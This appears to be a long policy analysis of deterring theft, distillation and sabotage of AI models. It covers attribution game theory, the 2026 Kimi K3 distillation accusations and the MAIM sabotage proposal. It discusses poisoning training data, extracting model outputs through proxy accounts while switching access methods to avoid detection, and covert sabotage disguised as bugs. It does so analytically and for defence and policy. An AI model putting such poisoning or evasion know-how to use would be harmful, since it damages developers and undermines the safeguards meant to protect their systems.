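The victim has its own calculation to make. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, assume that a victim gains y by retaliating against a guilty party, for instance by disrupting an attack that is still going on or by satisfying public anger. If it retaliates against an innocent party, it pays an extra cost, which they set at 1. When the victim believes with probability β (beta) that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth y − (1 − β) on average. The victim therefore retaliates only if

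β > 1 − y

If punishing the guilty party is worth 0.3, the victim has to be more than 70% sure. That standard is hard to meet for a spoiled training run. In the earlier example, three pieces of evidence brought the probability of sabotage to 98%. If other evidence then pointed to a particular government with 60% confidence, the chance that this government was guilty would be only 59%.

Victims have made mistakes of this kind. In 1998, while preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense found intruders taking sensitive data from military networks. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into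 its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one.

Sometimes the doubt never goes away. A 2018 draft by Baliga and colleagues mentions a worm found on US military computers in 2008. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency had planted it through a USB drive, but some people thought it was so unsophisticated that it might have got in by accident.

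### Cover from a more aggressive suspect

Baliga and colleagues' main result concerns how suspects affect one another. Their model has one defender and n potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike in each round. That attacker strikes if its gain, xᵢ, is larger than the resulting increase in the chance of retaliation. The model sets the attacker's loss from retaliation at 1, so the attacker is deterred when q × R > G, with R equal to 1.

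The defender doesn't see who attacked, or whether anyone did. It receives a signal s, which stands for all the evidence it has, such as the systems affected, the servers involved and the style of any malicious code. One possible signal is "business as usual", after which the defender never retaliates. Let πᵢ(s) be the chance of signal s when attacker i strikes, and π₀(s) its chance when nobody does. If aᵢ is the chance that i attacks in a given round and a₀ the chance that nobody does, the defender's belief that i is guilty is

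βᵢ(s) = aᵢπᵢ(s) / (a₀π₀(s) + a₁π₁(s) + … + aₙπₙ(s))

The defender's belief about one suspect depends on how often the others attack. Suppose a government suspects two states, A and B, of sabotaging training runs. Investigators find a type of malware that appears in 80% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. If each state has attacked ten times, the malware has appeared in eight of B's attacks and two of A's, so the government can be 80% sure that B is responsible. If A had attacked 40 times instead, the malware would have appeared in eight of A's attacks as well, and confidence in B would fall to 50%. A government that needs to be 70% sure before it retaliates would then not retaliate against B, even though B's behavior is the same in both cases.

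Because B faces less risk, it attacks more, which makes A less suspect. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. This process has a limit because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the others. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has a single equilibrium. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga describes the effect when Russia is the usual suspect: "anybody can hack us and we would think it’s likely Russia".

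Attackers also deliberately imitate actors the defender already suspects. According to US authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, an attacker prefers to imitate an actor that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against that actor. American developers currently pay most attention to Chinese laboratories, so a saboteur from elsewhere would have good reason to rent a Chinese proxy network. Even without any deception, requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi went through the same pool of accounts, which made it somewhat harder to tell which company had sent them.

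### When better detection weakens deterrence

A victim that detects more attacks can end up deterring fewer of them. Baliga and colleagues show this with an invented case in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran has to be more than 75% sure before it retaliates.

Over 900 rounds, each attacker gets 300 opportunities. At first Israel attacks 240 times and Saudi Arabia 150 times, because each holds back when its gain would be small. Iran misses a third of the attacks and receives either an "Israeli" or a "Saudi" signal from each of the rest. The "Israeli" signal appears 210 times, 160 of them after Israeli attacks, so when Iran sees it, Iran is 76% sure that Israel attacked and retaliates against Israel. The "Saudi" signal appears 50 times, always after Saudi attacks, so Iran retaliates against Saudi Arabia.

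Iran then improves its detection and catches the 80 Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the "Saudi" signal. Only 50 of the 130 attacks with that signal are now Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees the signal. Saudi Arabia responds by using all 300 of its opportunities. As a result, 50 more Saudi attacks produce the "Israeli" signal, and Iran's confidence in that signal falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, Israel also uses every opportunity, and the number of attacks rises from 390 to 600.

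An AI developer could have the same problem with a monitor that catches many more damaged training runs but can't distinguish a rival's sabotage from an insider's. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* concludes that a defender is sometimes better off not detecting attacks it can't attribute. That goes too far for AI systems, because a developer that finds corrupted data can remove it and repair the model even if it never learns who was responsible. The deterrence model leaves out this benefit.

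Learning to recognise conclusive proof can also make attacks more likely. In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the code makes American officials certain who attacked, but when it is absent they are more inclined to think the alarm was false, so they retaliate less often after ambiguous evidence that used to be enough. North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%. Tamper-evident logs could have a similar effect on an AI developer, which might treat a failed run with clean logs as an accident even when a skilled saboteur had left them clean.

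Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. One is reducing false alarms, because each remaining alarm is stronger evidence of an attack. A developer that gets better at recognising faulty chips therefore makes its threats more credible, even if it catches no more saboteurs. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender identifies the newly detected attackers correctly, or if the extra detection doesn't affect how well it identifies attackers.

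### Attackers who cannot be hurt

Edwards and colleagues model a "blame game" with only one attacker and one victim. They focus on whether the victim has any useful way to respond, a question that Baliga and colleagues set aside. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning public blame or a counterattack would hurt it, or not. The victim is either knowledgeable, meaning it knows which type of attacker it faces, or has to guess.

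A victim that has to guess gains g if it blames a vulnerable attacker, and pays C if it blames one it can't hurt, for instance because it looks weak. Staying silent costs it n, perhaps through public criticism. If v is its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, blaming is worth vg − (1 − v)C and silence is worth −n. The victim should therefore blame the attacker when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

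With g = 6 and C = 10, v has to exceed 62.5% if a developer's failed training run is secret, because the developer faces no public criticism and n is 0. If customers know about the damage and demand a response, n might be 6, and v only has to exceed 25%. Edwards and colleagues see this kind of pressure in the American decision to blame Russia for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would influence Russia. Secrecy therefore protects an attacker both because fewer people investigate the damage and because the victim faces little criticism for staying silent.

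In the game, when the victim isn't confident enough to blame on a guess, a vulnerable attacker is deterred only if k × l > G, where k is the chance that the victim is knowledgeable and l is the attacker's loss from being blamed. An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's attribution. When North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States knew of no comparable target in North Korea to hit in return. A state without an advanced AI industry would be similarly hard to punish in kind, which also limits proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage.

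Edwards and colleagues also find that unequal abilities can be dangerous. A country that can't attribute attacks and doubts it could hurt the attacker is likely to become a victim, and it may strike first because it has little to lose. Better attribution on both sides could therefore make peace more stable. But in their game the victim knows it has been attacked, so the game can't show how deterrence works when a developer mistakes a sabotaged model for a mediocre one.

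### Better investigation of serious attacks

In *Tipping the Scales*, Lindsay (2015) argues that attribution improves as the stakes rise, because victims investigate serious attacks more thoroughly. According to Edwards and colleagues, he concludes that deterrence works for high-value targets, but defence is a better investment for lower-value ones. On this view, the many small attacks that go unpunished are weak evidence of whether a government could deter a large one.

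The argument applies well to the theft of a leading model's weights once the owner has discovered it. The owner and its government would have strong reasons to search access logs, question employees and use intelligence sources. An attacker would expect this, and so might put the chance of correct attribution at 80% rather than 60%.

It applies less well to an attack that nobody recognises. Investigators put effort into incidents that look serious, and a high-stakes attack may not look serious. The engineers targeted by fast16 were apparently working on nuclear weapons, yet no known investigation by the victim identified the malware. High stakes help in such a case only if the developer responds to them by keeping better records and running more checks before anything goes wrong. High stakes also increase the attacker's gain, so the punishment has to be larger too.

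### Retaliation without courtroom proof

A government can act on evidence that would not convince a judge. Finlay and Payne, in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, explain that a state is legally responsible only for unlawful conduct that can be attributed to it. But officials can expel diplomats, restrict exports or carry out a secret operation based on an intelligence assessment. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government generally traces major cyber operations successfully but finds it harder to establish publicly credible proof. A victim may not need to identify an attacker who is trying to force a concession, because the demand reveals what the attacker cares about, but quiet sabotage and theft come with no demand.

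A lower standard of proof raises the chance of a response, but it also exposes innocent parties to punishment. In the worked chain, a government that responds 80% of the time instead of 50% raises q from 0.075 to 0.12. Suppose it also mistakes ordinary failures for sabotage often enough that an innocent state has a 5% chance of being punished. Attacking then raises that state's risk of punishment by only 0.07, slightly less than the original 0.075. The danger of punishing an innocent party is greatest for failed training runs, because ordinary failures are common, and small for stolen weights, because a matching fingerprint already makes an accident unlikely.

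Officials who are unsure of the culprit may prefer a limited sanction because it does less harm if they are wrong. However, Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weaker weapon to the defender's options can reduce deterrence, since the defender may use it when it would otherwise have used a stronger one. In their model, adding a weapon more destructive than any the defender already has always strengthens deterrence, but the model leaves out some of the dangers of such weapons, including the consequences of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

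### Deterrence by denial

A defender can also discourage attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. Let s be the attacker's chance of success and c the cost of trying. The attacker gives up when

q × R + c > s × G

If an attempt costs $1 million and success is worth $20 million, the attacker gives up once its chance of success falls below 5%, even with no chance of punishment, so the defender doesn't have to identify anyone. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* says that attribution problems don't strongly hinder denial, entanglement or norms as ways of preventing attacks. Entanglement means that the attacker depends on the victim and would suffer from the damage too.

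Denial is best suited to weight theft, because the thief has to get a large file out of a system the owner controls. Gekker and colleagues recommend confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and code while the model runs. Someone who poisons web pages is harder to discourage, because writing 250 documents costs almost nothing and the attacker can keep trying. The same goes for extraction, even where OpenAI's safeguards block most attempts to obtain hidden reasoning.

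Denial is also the response that works best against attacks nobody notices. A filter can remove a poisoned document without anyone recognising it as poison, and a second reviewer can stop a harmful code change whether it was malicious or a mistake. But the developer may not know how well these defences work, because it doesn't see the attacks that succeed unnoticed or the ones its defences discouraged.

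Entanglement can offer some protection. For example, a laboratory that trains on Claude's answers has a reason not to sabotage Claude. Norms depend partly on attribution. A government may respect a norm out of conviction, but one that cares only about its reputation can break it whenever it expects to stay anonymous.

### A declared US policy

A national deterrence strategy came first in Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 ranking. It would commit the US government to respond to the theft of model weights, attacks on AI infrastructure and other hostile acts against American AI. The responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, largely classified document would guide government departments, and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement would warn adversaries.

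Gekker and colleagues argue that the current situation invites attacks because private companies own the leading models and the government has made no clear commitment about how it would respond if someone stole or sabotaged them. No office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. They suggest that independent researchers first work out which responses would suit different acts, such as weight theft, sabotage, attacks through suppliers and the coercion of employees. Officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and others would then have to agree on a policy.

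A declaration would mainly affect the last step of the chain. If it raised the chance of a response from 50% to 90%, q would rise from 0.075 to 0.135, and the attacker's loss from punishment would have to be about seven times the gain instead of 13. It would not help a developer that hadn't noticed an attack. Gekker and colleagues want the policy to cover cases in which an adversary disputes responsibility, but after a failed training run, the developer first has to work out whether there was an adversary at all.

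Baliga and colleagues' model supports committing in advance to retaliate, but only after some kinds of evidence. When the defender can make such commitments, no attacker attacks more, and attacks may fall. In one example, the defender commits to retaliating 75% of the time after strong evidence, up from 50%, and stops retaliating after ambiguous evidence. The firmer threat deters so many attacks that ambiguous evidence becomes more likely to be a false alarm. Applied to AI, this suggests a firm commitment to punish weight theft when a fingerprint matches and intelligence identifies the thief, and restraint when the only evidence is a model that performs worse than expected.

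The model also implies that a defender should not aim its threat only at the most aggressive countries. A commitment to retaliate is most useful against attackers who are easy to identify or close to giving up. A policy written only with China in mind could leave other states free to attack and let China take the blame.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that declaring certain AI assets vital could advertise their value and vulnerability, and that a rigid promise could force the government to escalate or back down in public. They want the policy settled before a major incident so that officials don't have to improvise under pressure, as they might when threatening sanctions over a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

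## Accusation and response in the Kimi K3 dispute

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the language model Kimi K3. US officials soon accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Claude, and threatened sanctions. They published their conclusions but very little of the evidence, so other governments and companies that use Chinese models had to decide whether to believe them.

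### From the April memorandum to the September advisory

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum on distillation to the heads of US government departments on 23 April 2026. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as Asia Times reports. He committed the administration to sharing information with US companies, helping them coordinate and developing best practices. He promised only to "explore a range of measures" to punish those responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that none of this had yet had consequences for anyone, and a writer at Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

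The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message. President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing in May to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs well at a lower price than many rivals. The model's release set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor. On 22 July, Kratsios posted on X that the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, an advanced Anthropic model, to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between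 access methods to avoid detection.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Proving the chip accusation would not support the distillation accusation, since a company can train on banned chips without copying anyone's model.

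Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which restricts companies' access to American technology. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The Indian Express reports that on 27 July China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and threatened "all necessary measures" if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

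China had carried out a similar threat a month earlier. After the Pentagon expanded its list of companies it links to China's military, Beijing barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September. They named six Chinese companies and repeated Kratsios's central claim, writing that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

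### Three claims in one accusation

The accusation against Moonshot combines three claims: that it queried Claude, that it trained K3 on the answers, and that K3's abilities depend on that training. A company could query Claude without training on the answers, or train on them and gain little.

There is good public evidence that Moonshot queried Claude, chiefly the account metadata that Anthropic described in February and the forwarded customer requests it reported in September. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders haven't seen the metadata. But Moonshot's reported denial is about where K3's performance came from, not whether anyone at the company queried Claude. The February evidence predates Fable 5, so it can't show that Moonshot used that model.

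Much less is public about whether Moonshot trained K3 on the answers. Kratsios and the agencies say it did, but have not released records. Anthropic says Moonshot built a system to turn forwarded exchanges into training data, which would show preparation but not that the data went into K3. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. They describe researchers collecting answers and code from American models, and companies writing software to automate the work. This independent evidence makes the claim about K3 more plausible, but it concerns Chinese developers in general.

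K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can examine it, though comparing weights would not reveal distillation. Anthropic could instead check whether K3 reproduces an unusual answer that Claude gave only to suspected accounts. Neither Anthropic nor the US government appears to have published such a test.

The public evidence is weakest on whether K3's abilities depend on Claude's answers. The agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. The scale suggests that the companies valued the answers, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved any model. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions, yet concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an earlier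 Just Security article by the same author, also concedes that outsiders find it hard to measure how much a model gains from distillation. Kratsios himself wrote in April that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

The direct way to measure the effect would be to train K3 twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do this, and repeating the whole training run would be very expensive. Repeating only the later stages would cost less and might be enough.

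Moonshot's explanation and the accusation could both be true. A better architecture can improve a model that has also learned from Claude. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers but gained little from them, it could honestly deny that distillation explains K3's performance. A reader might be 95% sure that Moonshot queried Claude, 80% sure that, if so, it trained K3 on the answers, and 50% sure that, if it did, K3 depends on them. For that reader, the chance that all three claims are true is only 38%.

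### Five weeks between Fable 5 and K3

Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5, a safety report on the model, on 9 June 2026. Stan wrote on 23 July that K3 had rattled Silicon Valley the week before, so the two releases were about five weeks apart. Any suspension of Fable 5 during that time would have left Moonshot less time to use it. Pretraining a model of K3's size usually takes months, so Moonshot must have finished most of it before it could query Fable 5.

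But distillation can happen late in training. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training. Moonshot could have finished pretraining in the spring, collected answers from Fable 5 in June, then fine-tuned the model on them and tested it in early July.

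Five weeks is enough time to collect the data, since Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days to operators linked to Alibaba. The dataset also does not need to be large. A million answers averaging 2,000 tokens total 2 billion tokens, about 0.015% of the 13 trillion on which Huawei says it trained Pangu.

The timing therefore doesn't refute the accusation, but it limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Moonshot can't have used Fable 5's answers for most of the pretraining that gave K3 its basic abilities. Those answers could still have significantly improved its coding, the skill that drew attention to K3.

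The timing objection also applies only to Fable 5. The agencies list several older Claude models that Moonshot allegedly used, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and K3 could have learned from those much earlier. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. Training on that model's answers would not be unauthorised copying of the kind the agencies describe, so a model's presence on the list doesn't by itself show wrongdoing.

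Anthropic could use its logs to count the requests from Moonshot's accounts that reached Fable 5 before K3's release. Moonshot could answer the accusation with a checkpoint of K3 from early June. If that checkpoint already performed nearly as well as the final version, Fable 5 can't have contributed much.

### The advisory's dates for DeepSeek

Public release dates contradict the agencies' account of DeepSeek. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but three of the twelve came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025, so it can't have trained that version on any of the three.

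Later versions with the same names explain part of this. In 2025, NIST tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. R1-0528 dates from 28 May, too early to have used GPT-5. DeepSeek released V3.1 about two weeks after GPT-5, which left time for at most a last round of fine-tuning. V3.2 is a better candidate because its final version appeared in December 2025, late enough for DeepSeek to have used all three American models. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, their list of models could be right, but "mid-2025" would still be wrong.

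The most likely explanation is a drafting error. The agencies may have gathered evidence through late 2025, a period they mention for other companies, and put the wrong end date on DeepSeek's entry. They don't appear to have published a correction.

This mistake weakens the advisory as evidence, because readers can't see the underlying intelligence and have to judge the agencies' care by the details they can check. DeepSeek's campaign may still have happened, and Anthropic had independently reported one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the advisory is unusually detailed. Names and dates made the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers more credible, but such details help an accuser only if they are right. The claim about Fable 5 and K3 appears in the same advisory, and outsiders have no public records to check it against.

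### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write that the six companies extracted data "likely with Chinese government awareness", and elsewhere "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They don't say that officials ordered, paid for or approved the campaigns, or specify which officials knew or when they found out. On the standard scale for US intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies were using this scale, they left at least a 20% chance that the government didn't know.

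By September, Chinese officials certainly knew of the allegations, because the United States had told them. The State Department's message came in April, and US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to Khaleej Times. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The agencies' phrase therefore adds information mainly about the period before April 2026, for which they give no public evidence.

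The documents Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation so that Chinese manufacturers can use AI more cheaply. A factory can distil its own model or one that a developer has published for that purpose, so this policy is weak evidence that officials supported fraudulent accounts at Anthropic.

An attribution has to answer six questions, and the question of whom the attacker acted for remains open. Under the usual rule of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, but not if it only knew about it. The agencies' wording supports a request that Beijing restrain its companies, and perhaps sanctions on those companies, but not a claim that China attacked American laboratories.

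### Secret evidence and independent judges

The agencies have good reason to keep their evidence secret, since publishing it could expose how they got it. US law also lets the government act without publishing much. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the records behind such decisions are often classified, which makes the decisions hard to overturn in court but also hard for the public to assess.

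But the United States can't shut down proxy networks in other countries by itself. An allied government has reason to ask for more than an assurance when Washington warns it about Moonshot, because it knows that Moonshot competes with American companies and that Washington wants to slow China's progress in AI. Its businesses may also use cheap Chinese models. Singh reports that even large American companies, including Uber and Airbnb, have acknowledged using some.

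Congress has considered a bill that would make more information public, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It was introduced in the House on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify who had extracted American models, by what methods and with what help from foreign governments. It would also create a public list of the companies responsible and require annual updates for three years. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* expects the process to yield findings on how much each laboratory relies on distillation, the question on which public evidence is weakest, but the accusing government would still write those findings.

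In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), the American research institute RAND proposed a more independent arrangement, an international consortium of experts from universities, companies and research organisations, with no governments as members. The consortium would investigate major cyber incidents with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings for others to review.

In the K3 dispute, Anthropic could show such a consortium its account records in confidence. The experts could check whether the metadata pointed to Moonshot's staff and how many requests had reached Fable 5 before K3's release. They would also need Moonshot's records or a successful test on K3 to find out whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. They would have no intercepted communications, so they could say little about what the Chinese government knew.

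METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows that outsiders can examine a company's private records and publish a useful account, but METR depended on the records OpenAI chose to supply. Choosing a consortium's members would also be difficult, because many people with the right expertise work for AI companies or receive money from them, and Beijing would have little reason to accept a panel made up mostly of Americans. Bessent threatened sanctions within a day of Kratsios's accusation, while a consortium would probably need months. A consortium would therefore be more useful for deciding whether penalties should continue, or for persuading other countries to join them, than for a first response.

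### Penalties by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese laboratory, or put one on the Entity List, because of distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing by mid-October. On 17 November, the Commerce Department answered a question from Reuters by pointing to earlier official statements, including Bessent's threat in July. The department added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. It had listed Zhipu in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

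The government did take other measures that affected Chinese AI companies, for different stated reasons.

| Measure in 2026 | Companies affected | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal order, 20 October | DeepSeek | Risk that government data reaches China, and supply-chain risk |
| Rule on overseas computing, in effect from 19 November | Companies based in China and other restricted countries | Closing a way around the controls on advanced chips |
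| Entity List additions, filed 23 November | Megaspeed and six others | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the removal order bans DeepSeek's products from federal civilian computer systems. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited a significant risk of diversion but didn't say that any had occurred. One of the other six companies is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake.

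The Commerce Department said it designed the rule on overseas computing to stop companies evading existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in other countries, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) gives the same official purpose and connects the timing to criticism of the department over chip smuggling. The rule could still easily look like a punishment, because Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all that access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

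The rule also does little to deter distillation, because it applies to a Chinese laboratory whether or not it distils anyone's model. It may even encourage distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power, because they can reuse many times an answer that took a lot of computing power to produce.

Diplomacy probably explains why Washington held back better than a lack of proof does, since the standard for an Entity List decision is low. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In November, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.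 Beijing can also retaliate where the United States is vulnerable. *The Case for Imposing Costs* points to critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

The American companies' defences against distillation seem to have hindered Chinese laboratories more than Bessent's threat has. Zhipu missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards were partly responsible. The Business Times reported that the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. If that is right, Moonshot was relying on distillation to some extent by late 2026, though this doesn't show how much of K3 came from Claude.

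## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from racing to build the most powerful AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

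### The feared bid and the ladder of responses

The proposal is motivated by fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone possessed it might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and they couldn't rely on a promise that it wouldn't. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider the most plausible route to dominance to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

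Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that any capable state would sabotage a rival's project before this could happen, and that every government would foresee the sabotage and hold back from the attempt. This is mainly deterrence by denial, because a state gives up a project it expects to fail. The possible responses escalate in steps, and the victim learns more from each step than from the one before.

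| Step | Example | What the victim probably notices |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents find out how far a rival's project has got | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | A recruited insider corrupts the training data | A disappointing model |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre's cooling system | An attack, though perhaps not who ordered it |
| Physical strike | Missiles hit a data centre | An attack and usually its source |
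| Broader hostilities | A threat to targets unrelated to AI | A threat, its source and a demand |

The proposal's original executive summary, posted as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), says states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. A later version says they may threaten to. The change matters because sabotage can slow a project even if nobody detects it, but a threat has no effect on a government that doesn't know about it.

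### A warning that looks like a bug

Suppose a Chinese agency secretly corrupts the data in an American training run, hoping that Washington will give up fully automated AI research. The engineers get a poor result, fix what looks like a bug and start again. China has gained perhaps six weeks. But nobody in Washington knows the run was sabotaged, so the sabotage doesn't serve as a warning, and the government may respond to the poor result by buying more chips.

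Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to be secret, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to give a saboteur cover. But they also want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and they don't want rivals to misread one another's actions. The cover lasts only as long as the victim believes the failure was an accident, and during that time the victim learns nothing from the sabotage.

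If China makes sure that American officials recognise the sabotage, it warns them but also gives them a reason to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear strike in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The deterrence policy that Gekker and colleagues recommend would also commit the US government to respond to sabotage of American AI, yet under MAIM Washington would have to expect such sabotage from its rivals.

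Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state disrupts a project because the project is dangerous, not because the state was attacked, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who would never learn who was responsible. They are right that the developer doesn't need to identify the saboteur, since a government that knew someone was ruining a third of its large training runs might abandon the next one anyway.

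But that government would still have to know that the failures were deliberate, which is one of the six questions an attribution has to answer. It would also need to know what provoked them. If the government expected sabotage whatever it did, it would have no reason to avoid a recursion in particular. Hendrycks and Khoja add that when other communication has failed, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Sabotage can send that message only if the victim recognises it as sabotage, so this reply doesn't work for an operation that passes as an accident.

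Covert sabotage might also stop a project by convincing engineers that their method doesn't work. The engineers targeted by fast16 may have reached a similar conclusion about their designs. The effect would last until another laboratory made the method work, and the rival government would learn nothing from it about what its opponents will tolerate.

### Private signals and patterns of failure

Some research on covert action suggests a middle course, in which the rival government recognises an operation and the public doesn't. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that states can show resolve through secret operations, because the other side's intelligence services notice them. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew, and both governments kept quiet. Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) explains their silence as a way to avoid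 public pressure to widen the war.

The Americans had heard Russian on the pilots' radios, which had no innocent explanation. A failed training run nearly always has one, so a saboteur who wants to send a warning has to show that the failure was deliberate. Poznansky and Perkoski, in *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018), argue that states are most likely to claim a cyber operation when they want to coerce an opponent, and that they do so privately. For example, a Chinese envoy could tell the White House which file a Chinese agency had altered and how, before the engineers had found the change. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A channel like that could carry such a message.

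If a rival government sent an envoy to tell Washington that it had sabotaged an American AI project, the project's engineers would fix the vulnerability it had used, and Washington could publish the confession. The claim could also be false, since a government that learned of an accidental failure through spying could take credit for it. To be believed, the envoy would have to describe the cause in detail, because knowing the date of the failure would prove little.

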